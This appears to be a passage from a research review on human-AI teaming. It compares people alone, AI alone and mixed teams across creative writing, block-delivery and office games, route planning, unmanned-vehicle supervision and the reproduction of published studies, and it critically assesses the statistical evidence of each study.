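The most hopeful result was for creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended instead of choosing an option or giving a number. Average synergy was 0.19 for these tasks and −0.27 for decision tasks. The difference was statistically significant, but the figure for creation tasks was not significantly above zero (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

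The creative advantage may partly reflect how poorly AI wrote at the time. In the creation studies, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52, which suggests that people were generally better than the AI at these tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed task type and relative ability separately, so their results don't rule out this explanation.

More recent experiments use AI that writes far better, but many leave out the score that would settle the matter. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, run in 2024 with GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned people to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with individuals without AI, expert ratings of the final proposals were higher by:

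- 0.24 standard deviations for pairs without AI
- 0.37 for individuals with AI
- 0.39 for pairs with AI.

This is good evidence of augmentation from professionals working on their own company's problems. Among people using AI, pairs did almost no better on average than individuals, although pairs with AI were the most likely of any group to produce a proposal in the top tenth (about 15%, against 6% for individuals without AI). People using AI were also worse at recognising the best of their five initial ideas, picking it about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI.

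The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show synergy. That omission matters because many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. GPT-4 alone might have scored as well, or it might have scored much worse without the participants' knowledge of the business.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed two of the researchers behind a Penn State experiment that compared 68 human pairs with 72 human-AI pairs. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects and writing stories. The human-AI pairs came up with about 12 uses per object and the human pairs about 10, but the human pairs' ideas were more varied. The AI's ideas initially looked more original, but they were also about four times as long, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for length. The experiment suggests that another person is a better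 brainstorming partner than a chatbot if the aim is variety. It didn't test a person or an AI working alone, so it can't establish augmentation or synergy.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) did include all three scores, for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Players tried to find a hidden word, and after each guess they learned how close it was in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, usually with a new player in each round who saw the best guess so far. Groups of people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, averaged 87.8 points. Groups of Gemini alone averaged 65.3, and human groups scored in between.

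The AI players kept guessing words close to the best guess so far, even when that guess was a poor lead. People were more willing to try unrelated words, which gave the next AI player a better place to start. In mixed groups, the AI players scored much higher than they did among themselves, while individual people did about as well as in human groups. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 produced some of the gain (72.8 points), but making the AI's guesses more random produced none.

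This is real synergy, though part of the mixed groups' advantage was that they improved faster, since the human groups caught up by the last two rounds. The experiment didn't compare different ways of sharing the work. It assigned each round at random to a person or an AI, with people taking about half, so it can't show whether one well-timed human round would have helped as much.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) found that readers judged stories from AI-only groups more creative than those from human or mixed groups, but that the mixed groups ended up with the most varied stories.

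*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) compared several ways of writing stories with AI. Here too, the stories became less varied as the AI took on more of the work. In the design where the AI had the greatest role, quality was also lower than in the two designs that kept people involved in the early, preparatory stage, and the extra automation did not clearly save time. This study comes much closer to testing autonomy than the pooled studies do, but it lacks an AI-only group.

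Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, measured all three scores and also varied the person's role. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo handling each stage. Readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. But the AI stories were much more alike, scoring 0.19 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.53 for the human stories. Two AI stories written separately from the same prompt both featured a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

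The researchers then put people into a single role in an otherwise automated chain. People who revised the AI's drafts made the stories more varied but less creative. When people wrote the plan instead, the stories were also more varied, but their creativity ratings stayed at the AI's level, and the added variety remained after the AI's later rewriting. Because there was no synergy on creativity alone, a publisher who needed one story could have left people out, but one putting together an anthology would have wanted a person to plan each story and the AI to do the rest.

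## Robot teammates in a block-delivery game

The pooled experiments provide little evidence about the middle of the automation scale. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) comes close to a fair test of the claim, because it compares four degrees of autonomy for one software partner in the same game. The paper was a response to plans such as the US Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned vehicles, which treated greater autonomy as the way to improve performance.

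### The game and the four treatments

Blocks World for Teams is a computer-simulated game in which players collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them to a drop zone in a set order of colours. Each team had one person and one software agent, each moving a figure around the map. They couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room they were in. The person also gave the agent commands.

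The agent never made a mistake. It remembered every room it had visited, and it searched the way most human players did so that it would be easy to predict. Johnson and colleagues designed it this way so that nobody could blame a bad result on faulty automation or on people trusting it too much. The agent reported only that it had finished a task.

| Treatment | Typical command | What the agent decides |
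| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Go to that room", then "enter", then "pick up that block" | Nothing |
| 2 | "Go to that room and enter it" | Nothing, but it carries out several moves in a row |
| 3 | "Find a red block" | Which rooms to search |
| 4 | "Achieve the goal" | Which rooms to search, which colour to fetch, and whether to search or deliver |

Treatments 1 and 4 correspond to the two ends of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Each treatment offered only its own highest-level commands, so a player in treatment 4 couldn't send the agent to a particular room. Twenty-four students in Delft played each of the four treatments once.

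### Why performance might peak early

Johnson and colleagues expected giving the agent more autonomy to have two opposite effects. The person's workload would fall because they would have fewer commands to give, but opacity would rise, meaning the person would be less able to tell what the agent was doing or would do next. They predicted that the added opacity would eventually outweigh the reduced workload, so teams would do best somewhere short of full autonomy.

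*RT4T*, a later account of the experiment by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, explains why opacity should already rise in treatment 3. The person no longer knows which room the agent has chosen, and the agent chooses without knowing what the person has seen. If the person has just found no red blocks in a room, the agent may still search that room. In the terms of the earlier model, the person's input has some marginal value but cannot reach the agent.

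Treatment 4 can also lead to duplicated work, because the agent has no information about what the person is carrying. Suppose the team needs a red block and then a blue one, and the person is already carrying a red one. In treatment 3, the person would tell the agent to find a blue block. In treatment 4, the agent may fetch another red one, which wastes a trip even though both players acted sensibly.

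### What happened

As the agent's autonomy increased, players found it less demanding and gave it fewer commands, but they also felt less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. The changes in workload and awareness were both predicted, and their test statistics, 34.2 for workload and 49.7 for awareness, were well above the 7.8 needed for significance.

The agent also spent much less time idle because it no longer had to wait for commands, but the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks as before. The person's idle time fell only slightly.

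Three kinds of coordination problem were most common in treatment 4:

- Duplicated work. Both players sometimes held blocks of the same colour, although the team needed each colour only once. This hardly ever happened in the other treatments.
- Lost blocks. People dropped blocks in the hallway or delivered them in the wrong order ten times in total. Five of these errors were in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. Johnson and colleagues attribute the first group to opacity and the second to the heavy workload.
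- Blocked doorways. The agent stopped the person from entering a room far more often in treatment 4 than in any other.

The evidence from these measures is uneven. Duplicated work was almost bound to be most common in treatment 4, because the agent could choose a colour for itself only in that treatment. Only ten blocks were lost, and if blocks were equally likely to be lost in all four treatments, at least five of the ten would fall in treatment 4 about 8% of the time. The blocked doorways are stronger evidence, though Johnson and colleagues point out that waiting outside a door may sometimes be most efficient.

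### Did full autonomy slow the teams down?

The most direct measure of performance was the time a team took to deliver all the blocks. Average times followed the predicted pattern, improving with autonomy up to a point and then getting worse, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Differences at least this large would appear about one time in five even if autonomy had no effect on speed.

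Johnson and colleagues think that the variation between runs, about 160 seconds, hid the time lost to coordination errors, such as 30 seconds of duplicated work. This is plausible, as a rough calculation shows that the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of that size. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and a player's runs are independent, a gap between two treatments would have to be about 95 seconds to reach significance with 24 players. The experiment would have needed more than 400 players to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second gap.

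They also report that treatment 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants (20 of 24). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all four treatments were equally fast, each would still fail to come first for 75% of participants on average. Chance alone would produce a result at least this unfavourable to treatment 4 about a quarter of the time.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that full autonomy made teams slower, nor that it made them faster, even though the person steered only one figure by hand instead of two.

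The players' opinions were much clearer. When asked which team had performed best, 63% chose treatment 3 and only 17% chose treatment 4. They also most wanted to play treatment 3 again, for reasons such as "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". Some thought its agent was the cleverest, although the agent in treatment 4 could do more by itself. These results matter if people have to accept the system, but they don't make up for the inconclusive completion times.

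### Designing for interdependence

The treatments differ in both how many decisions the agent makes and which ones. Walking into a room seldom affects the other player, so little is lost when the agent does it alone. The choice of colour, however, depends on what the other player is fetching. This is an example of interdependence, which means that teammates' actions depend on one another and need coordinating.

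*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes hard from soft dependencies. A robot that can't open doors has a hard dependency on someone who can, because it can't do the job otherwise. Soft dependencies are opportunities to do the job better. A team can finish the block game without anyone mentioning where the red blocks are, but sharing that could save a teammate from searching for them.

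Coactive design is their method for building machines around these dependencies. Designers list the parts of a task, who can do each part and who could help, and only then decide what the machine should do alone. To work well with others, the machine has to be observable, predictable and directable, so that people can see its status, rely on what it will do next and change what it does. It also has to take account of what people are doing. Johnson and colleagues don't recommend maximising any of these, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little.

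An earlier paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also called *Coactive Design*, treats the ability to support interdependence as a third property of a machine, separate from self-sufficiency and self-directedness. The agent in treatment 4 had the other two properties, since it could do the whole task without direction, but it couldn't coordinate with its partner.

### Was autonomy the problem?

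The agent couldn't coordinate because Johnson and colleagues had deliberately limited its communication to reports of finished tasks. If it had been able to announce that it was fetching the red block, the person could have gone for the blue one. This might have eliminated much of the duplicated work without reducing the agent's autonomy.

Separating the two explanations would require a fifth treatment, in which the agent was as autonomous as in treatment 4 but also shared what it knew. Johnson and colleagues would probably accept much of this objection. They argue that many real systems are just as opaque, and they claim that more autonomy can make performance worse when designers neglect interdependence. That condition makes the claim much narrower, because teams might have done best at full autonomy if the agent had communicated more.

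The earlier *Coactive Design* paper reports a pilot study that suggests what was missing. Twelve people played the game in all-human teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of their communication was progress updates and information such as where particular colours were, and this share grew as the required order of blocks became more complex. The agent in the 2012 experiment could share almost none of this. The pilot doesn't show how much the talking helped, because it had no silent teams for comparison.

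### A simulated humanoid robot

The 2014 paper describes how the same approach worked on a harder task. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a spigot. DARPA limited the bandwidth to encourage autonomous solutions, but Johnson and colleagues chose to use more bandwidth so that the operator could stay involved. Their team came first of 26, with 52 out of 60 points, while the runners-up scored 39.

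During development, the team tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and replaying it. This often failed because the robot didn't always position its hand correctly and couldn't check its own grip. The team then let the operator preview each step, but if something was wrong, the operator could only abandon the attempt. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. In the competition's five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

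The operator also kept low-level control of the robot's individual arm joints. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient on-screen model of the arms, but without joint control for the rest, the team would have failed three of the five hose runs. In the block game, by contrast, players lost the lower-level commands each time the agent gained autonomy.

Keeping a person involved worked here, but for a different reason than in the block game. The robot was unreliable, and the operator could recognise objects and correct errors that the robot couldn't. The team made the robot autonomous where the operator had little to offer. For example, the robot controlled its own footsteps because a delay of at least half a second made it impractical for a person to help it balance. The competition can't show how much of the win was due to coactive design, because the teams differed in their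 software and skills as well as in how they used their operators.

### An agent that adjusts its autonomy

If the right amount of autonomy varies within a task, an agent could adjust its own during the task. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) tested this in an office game where a person and a simulated robot sort books, file documents and accept deliveries. Only the person can pick up documents and only the robot can pick up their labels, so neither can do the whole job alone. Fifty people took part, ten with each of five versions of the agent.

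| Agent's autonomy | When it notices a more important task for itself | Average score | Average number of commands from the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ignores it | 206 | 30 |
| Low | Asks the person what to do | 197.4 | 31 |
| Moderate | Suggests switching and waits for approval | 203.3 | 19 |
| High | Switches and informs the person | 210.9 | 16 |
| Adaptive | Depends on the situation | 220 | 17.5 |

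If the adaptive agent was confident which colour the person needed, it brought a label without asking; otherwise, it asked. It answered the doorbell when the person couldn't, but it asked before doing anything that required the person to change plans. Salikutluk and colleagues based these rules on earlier research and a pilot study with a similar version of the game.

The adaptive agent had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. Its lead over the high-autonomy agent was 9 points, while scores with either agent had a standard deviation of about 36. However, teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the high-autonomy and adaptive agents than with the other three. People could easily miss the doorbell because they saw only what was in front of them, and the agent didn't need their opinion to answer it.

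Among the four fixed levels, the most autonomous agent had the highest average score, which does not fit Johnson and colleagues' prediction. But this agent told people when it switched tasks and still obeyed their commands, so it was much less opaque than the partner in treatment 4. The result fits the view that poor communication caused the trouble in the block game, but the evidence is weak because the games differ and the scores were close.

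Communication also caused problems. The low-autonomy agent, which had the lowest average score, asked for instructions so often that people responded to only 27% of its messages. Some participants said they had missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. People also disliked suggestions to change what they were doing. One participant was annoyed when the agent asked them to accept a delivery, because they were already on their way past the door.

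Participants wanted the agent to adapt to them instead. One participant always tried to handle the books first and thought the agent should have noticed and started sorting them without being told.

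## Planning and scheduling with human guidance

The participant who always sorted the books first had a plan that the robot had no information about. Planning software also often lacks information that people have. A planning program searches for a good route or schedule using an objective, which is a formula that scores each possible plan, and constraints, which are rules every plan must obey. People write both in advance, and the plan that scores best under them may still be a poor one for the real problem.

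Suppose a van has to leave a depot, deliver to customers A, B and C, and return as soon as possible. The program has these driving times in minutes: depot to A 20, depot to B 30, depot to C 30, A to B 15, B to C 15, and A to C 25. The dispatcher has just heard that the bridge between A and B is closed, so that leg will take 35 minutes. The van has three possible routes, ignoring direction.

| Route | Program's estimate | Actual time |
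| --- | --- | --- |
| Depot, A, B, C, depot | 80 | 100 |
| Depot, A, C, B, depot | 90 | 90 |
| Depot, B, A, C, depot | 100 | 120 |

The program picks the first route because it scores the second as 10 minutes slower, but the dispatcher knows that the second is faster. More computing wouldn't help, because the program has already found the best answer to the problem it was given. Adding the dispatcher's information would save 10 minutes.

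The dispatcher could redraw the route by hand, or change the A to B time to 35 and let the program search again. Either works with three stops. But with ten stops there are 1,814,400 possible routes, and a dispatcher who redraws one by hand may avoid the bridge but miss the best way around it, so it is better to give the program the new travel time and let it search.

Some knowledge is harder to enter as a number. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe a scheduler that Howe and colleagues built for the US Air Force's satellite control network. When no schedule could satisfy every constraint, the program proposed schedules that violated some of them. The user chose among these and made room for emergency requests. Howe and colleagues argued that it was difficult to write down in advance everything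 the user cared about.

A program can also do badly on the problem it was given. When there are too many plans to check them all, many programs start with one plan and keep making small changes that improve it. This can end at a local optimum, a plan that no single small change would improve even though a much better plan exists.

### How people steer a search

Human-guided search, a method from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, mainly addresses this second problem. In *Human-Guided Simple Search* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2000), people helped a simple program escape local optima while it planned delivery routes. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) applied the method to other problems with a stronger algorithm. Tabu search makes the best available change even if it worsens the plan, and temporarily rules out reversing it, so the program can escape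 some local optima without help.

A session goes like this:

1. The computer displays one complete plan, such as a route on a map.
2. The person gives each part of the plan a high, medium or low "mobility". The program can move high-mobility parts and can't alter low-mobility ones. It can shift medium-mobility parts only as a side effect of moving something else.
3. The person starts the search. The program looks for better plans within those limits and reports its best score so far, and the person decides when to stop it.
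4. The person keeps the result, changes it by hand or returns to an earlier plan, then sets new limits and searches again.

These limits can shrink a search enormously. Seven items in a row have 5,040 possible orders. If the program can only swap neighbours and the third item has low mobility, the first two items and the last four become separate problems, with 2 × 24 = 48 orders between them. Giving the fifth and sixth items medium mobility stops them from swapping with each other, which leaves 24. (The example comes from Klau and colleagues, who give 12, apparently without counting the swap of the first two items.)

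In one test problem, a van has to deliver as many packages as possible without exceeding a maximum distance. Its route may include a cluster of customers far from everyone else. Dropping one or two of these customers saves little distance, so the program is unlikely to try dropping them all. A person can see the cluster on the map, remove it, and set those customers to low mobility so that the program can't put them back. The score falls at first, but the van now has spare distance for other customers. Most single attempts failed to produce a new best plan, but a series of them often did.

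### Comparisons with unguided search

Klau and colleagues trained students for two to four hours and then gave them ten minutes per problem. Some problems involved deliveries to 300 customers, and others involved rearranging a network diagram so that fewer lines crossed. The table compares the students' results with those of the same tabu search running unguided, over 20 trials of each type.

| Unguided running time | Delivery: guided better / worse | Diagram: guided better / worse / tied |
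| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 14 / 3 / 3 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 11 / 6 / 3 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | 10 / 8 / 2 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | 9 / 9 / 2 |

On average, the unguided search needed 61 minutes to match the results of ten minutes of guided search on deliveries, and 79 minutes on diagrams. The times varied widely, and on half the delivery problems the unguided search overtook the students within 20 minutes. Guidance took ten minutes of the students' time to save about an hour of computer time, which is worthwhile only if someone needs the answer soon or the computer would never find it on its own.

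When both the users and the program had more time, the difference between guided and unguided search was small. Experienced users, including some of the researchers, spent half an hour on plans that the program had already worked on for five hours. They improved the average scores by 1% or less. Another ten hours of unguided search produced slightly worse results than the users did on deliveries and factory scheduling, and slightly better results on diagrams. There were only 18 trials.

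People did better at problems they could judge by eye. In one test in *Human-Guided Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2003), users packed rectangles into as short a strip as possible. The program first ran alone for two hours on each of 15 problems. Users then tried to get 1% closer to the optimum, and they succeeded every time, in about 15 minutes on average. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because only the users had a target.

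All these experiments scored plans by the program's own objective. They show that people can help a program search, but they don't test what a person adds by knowing something the program doesn't, such as that a bridge is closed.

### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

A person has more chances to notice something the program has missed when conditions change during the task. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this in a simulated military mission in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. One operator supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and an unmanned boat, which had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones.

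The vehicles divided the work by auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan. When idle, they searched for new targets, but they planned only four waypoints ahead because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path. The operator could ask for a search of a distant area or change which tasks a proposed plan included, but couldn't steer a vehicle. The operator also had to identify targets and approve weapons.

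Cummings and colleagues compared operators who worked with the planner against one person who accepted every plan and never asked for a search. Since even this obedient operator had duties that the software couldn't perform, the comparison measures the value of guiding the planner, not of having a person at all. The guided teams:

- found up to 50% more targets, and over 20% more however often new plans arrived
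- searched up to 30% more area when new plans arrived every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more when they arrived every 120 seconds
- did no better at keeping track of targets or destroying hostile ones.

This pattern fits the planner's weakness. The planner calculated quickly but was short-sighted about where to search, while the operator could see the whole map. Some of the gain in area may have come from replanning too often, though. The vehicles searched only when they had spare time, and with longer gaps between plans, the planner covered more area even without guidance.

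The 50% figure is also based on only nine of the 31 operators, the ones who consistently looked at new plans when prompted, as instructed. The comparison leaves out the other 22 because the nine performed significantly better. It shows what good collaborators can add, but it is weak evidence of what the average operator would add.

### Accepting the planner or fighting it

The nine collaborators changed about 30% of the plans they saw, so they didn't simply obey. By contrast, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replans increased their own workload and made the vehicles less effective. Their interventions themselves disrupted the work, which is a different problem from misjudging advice. But part of the gap may reflect skill, because operators chose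 how to behave and the nine collaborators played more video games than average.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, report that about 35% of participants in the earlier experiment found the planner frustrating. They then gave 29 operators a dial for setting the time between prompts, from one second to six minutes. Operators tended to stay near the setting they started with. The median interval was 30 seconds for those who started at 30 seconds and about 93 seconds for those who started at 120. Operators who started with more frequent prompts performed significantly worse, even though they could change the interval.

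Too much trust also hurt performance. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* reports that frequent gamers tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than gamers primed to trust it more. Because the researchers set the priming, this is better evidence that trust affects results than the comparison between operators who chose their own approach.

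Beyond some point, more intervention seems to add work without improving the result. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, analysed data from a simulated rescue in which pairs of people supervised 24 robots searching a building for victims. Those who took manual control of a robot most often felt more time pressure than those who did so moderately often, but they didn't perform significantly better.

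In a 1994 study of flight planning, Layton, Smith and McCoy found that the timing of the computer's suggestion affected which options people considered. This is a problem if the person's job is to notice what the program left out. A dispatcher who sees the 80-minute route first may spend the time checking it instead of thinking about the roads.

### Letting people change the objective

One remedy for a program with the wrong objective is to let the operator change it. Clare and colleagues tested this in the same vehicle simulation by letting operators choose, during the mission, which goals the planner should weigh. Operators were most confident and rated their own performance highest when they could select several goals at once, but mission performance didn't differ significantly.

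Clare and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people planned drone missions, with instructions to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the mission time. On those two measures, the best plans came from a version of the software that didn't let people change the objective. Afterwards, participants said they had also considered other factors and set their own limits on risk.

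They may have made the plans worse, or safer in a way that the two measures did not capture. The same problem applies to the dispatcher's route, which is 10 minutes slower by the program's estimate. An evaluation that uses the program's own objective will count every correction of that objective as a mistake. Telling a good correction from a bad one requires an outside measure, such as when the van actually gets back.

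### Better solvers and fuller models

One objection is that better software will leave people with less to add, and the experiments on human-guided search offer some support for this. On the delivery problem, an older exhaustive algorithm needed more than 150 minutes on its own to match what it achieved in ten minutes with human guidance. Unguided tabu search matched that guided result in 29 minutes, so a better algorithm had replaced much of what the person contributed.

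In protein folding, users had to arrange a chain of amino acids on a grid. Klau and colleagues found that people struggled to guide the search, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. The automatic search nevertheless set new records on the three longest test problems in the literature, using a type of move that the researchers had invented to help users adjust the chain by hand. The move was an important human contribution, but once the researchers had built it into the software, the search no longer required human guidance.

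Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance would become more or less valuable as algorithms got faster. Their problems had at most several hundred elements, few enough to fit on a screen, and a person would have more trouble guiding an algorithm on a larger problem. All the experiments described here are more than ten years old, and none used a language model, so they can't show whether people would still improve the plans current software produces.

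Helping a stuck search is probably the human contribution most at risk of being replaced, since more computing power can do the same job. A faster solver would not help with the closed bridge, because it would still send the van there. A live traffic feed would solve that problem, and the dispatcher would no longer need to report the closure. A language model might turn "the bridge is closed" into a constraint, so that the dispatcher would not have to edit a table of driving times, but someone or something would still have to report the closure.

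## Checking published research with more or less AI

A language model can help a person check a published study, or it can do most of the checking itself. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared both arrangements with people working without AI. The main task was computational reproduction, running a study's original code on its original data to see whether it produces the published numbers. This is often tedious because the code may need software that the authors forgot to list, or look for files in a folder that exists only on their computer.

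### The three kinds of team

Brodeur and colleagues held seven one-day events between February and November 2024, with 288 participants ranging from master's students to professors. They randomly formed teams of about three from people who used the same statistics package (Stata or R) and attended in the same way, in person or online. They then randomly assigned the 103 teams to three conditions:

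- Human-only (33 teams, 92 people). These teams couldn't use any AI.
- AI-assisted (35 teams, 93 people). These could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- AI-led (35 teams, 103 people). These had to work through ChatGPT, and the rules barred them from reading the article or looking at the data or code.

An AI-led team uploaded the files and first asked ChatGPT to run the analysis in its own Python environment. If that failed, the team could run code on its own computers, but only if ChatGPT had provided it. People could correct file paths themselves. The organisers relied on the teams to follow these rules, and any cheating would probably have made the AI look better than it was. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, OpenAI's main models at the time, and everyone who had to use it received an hour of training.

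Each team got one of 12 studies from leading journals and had seven hours for three tasks:

- Reproduce a few results that the organisers had chosen. Success meant running the authors' code and getting numbers in line with the article. The organisers had already managed this with minimal changes, so every team had a task that was possible.
- Find coding errors. An error was major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested, for instance by changing the outcome variable. Minor errors were easy to fix and left the claims intact.
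- Propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test how far a result depends on the authors' choices. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the study's method. Rerunning the analysis after correcting a major error also counted.

### Results

The last two columns show differences from human-only teams, with 95% intervals. They adjust for the event, the software and the make-up of the team, so they don't exactly match the raw scores.

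| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | AI-assisted, difference | AI-led, difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | −2 points (−14 to 11) | −59 points (−77 to −41) |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
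| Proposed a good check | 100% | 100% | 83% | −1 point (−6 to 5) | −17 points (−30 to −3) |
| Proposed two | 88% | 86% | 63% | −1 point (−22 to 19) | −25 points (−46 to −4) |
| Ran a good check | 94% | 94% | 57% | −3 points (−16 to 9) | −32 points (−52 to −13) |
| Ran two | 79% | 80% | 46% | −1 point (−23 to 22) | −29 points (−54 to −4) |

Teams did worse on nearly every measure when ChatGPT led. Even the AI-led teams that reproduced the published results took 180 minutes on average, compared with 82 for human-only teams (p < 0.001).

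AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams on any outcome. Human-only teams already had a reproduction rate of 94%, which left little room for improvement. Some of the intervals for robustness checks are wide enough to include a gain or loss of about 20 points. AI-assisted teams weren't faster either (93 minutes, p = 0.51), although their members later said in focus groups that the AI had sped up their work.

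They also found about one fewer major error per team. Assignment was random, so weaker researchers probably don't explain the difference, but it is less certain than the interval suggests. The counts varied widely (human-only teams averaged 1.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6), and human-only teams using Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. Each event also included two studies with errors the organisers already knew about. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more of these errors than human-only teams, with an interval from −5 to 14. All three kinds of team missed most of them, about 85% on average.

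Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people with ChatGPT may have relied on it too much or felt less responsible for the result. But among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than those that used it more, which doesn't fit well with over-reliance. That difference wasn't significant, so the cause remains unclear.

### What the AI-led teams lost

The people in AI-led teams had much the same backgrounds as everyone else, but the rules stopped them from looking at the material. They found 0.89 fewer errors in the regression analysis (interval 0.25 to 1.52) and 0.65 fewer transcription errors (0.05 to 1.25), such as an article that prints 0.034 where the code gives −0.034. Spotting a missing minus sign takes little expertise, so part of the shortfall came from not being able to see the material. The difference in data preparation errors wasn't clear. AI-led teams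 didn't report clearly more false errors, which suggests that ChatGPT's main weakness was overlooking real ones.

Six of the 35 AI-led teams proposed no good robustness check, mostly because their proposals were unclear or repeated analyses the original authors had already run. Someone who had read the article could have caught the repetition.

In the focus groups, held in April 2025 with 25 participants, members of AI-assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, while keeping control of the analysis. AI-led teams had to hand over whole stages and then spent a long time debugging when ChatGPT made mistakes. The participants already knew the main results, so their accounts illustrate the findings but add little independent support.

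The AI-led condition resembles the most autonomous treatment in the block-delivery game because in both, people were present but much of what they could have contributed couldn't reach the machine. Its score doesn't measure AI working alone, since a person still had to pass files and code back and forth, and ChatGPT's own environment ran Python while the studies used Stata or R.

The gap in reproduction rates between AI-led and human-only teams exceeded 50 percentage points at most events and was slightly smaller at the last one. Error detection showed no such improvement. Events averaged only five AI-led teams, so one team could change the AI-led rate by 20 points, and a slight narrowing at one event is very little evidence of improvement.

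### Agents that reproduce papers alone

Brodeur and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, 18 months after the last event, and wrote that the 37% was probably a lower bound on what autonomous AI could do. By then, coding agents could install missing software, run code and fix errors without anyone relaying messages.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data and code from 54 papers, with no human help. There were 221 tasks in total, such as reporting a particular coefficient, and an agent was counted as reproducing a paper only if it got all of that paper's tasks right.

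| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers fully reproduced | Tasks where the code never ran properly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

Claude Code fixed missing packages and broken file paths by itself in every case, which Codex often couldn't do. Codex's score for whole papers was no better than the AI-led teams' 37%, though reproducing a whole paper was probably a stricter standard than reproducing a few selected results.

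CORE-Bench, an older benchmark, gives a rough idea of how agents' performance has changed. In 2024, the best agent on its hardest tasks scored 19% using GPT-4o, one of the models in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Alizadeh and colleagues later ran the social science part with titles and authors' names removed, and Claude Code, one of two agents tested, got 89% of tasks right. Both agents scored 100% when the names were left in, which suggests that they could work out some answers without doing the analysis.

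The best agent has therefore closed most of the gap in rerunning existing code. Alizadeh and colleagues had no human teams, so we don't know how it would compare with people on the same papers. With few exceptions, they also kept only results that had come out the same in three manual runs. Ordinary papers are harder to reproduce. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that human teams could fully reproduce 58% of articles from the authors' final dataset and only 28% from the raw data.

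Other agents have worked without the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods for 48 papers, with the results removed. The best agent, GPT-5.4 running in a program called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. Whole papers were much harder. Even the most successful agents earned the top grade, given for nearly exact numbers, on only about a fifth of them. GPT-5.4 got only 75% of signs right in a different program, so the result also depends on the software around the model.

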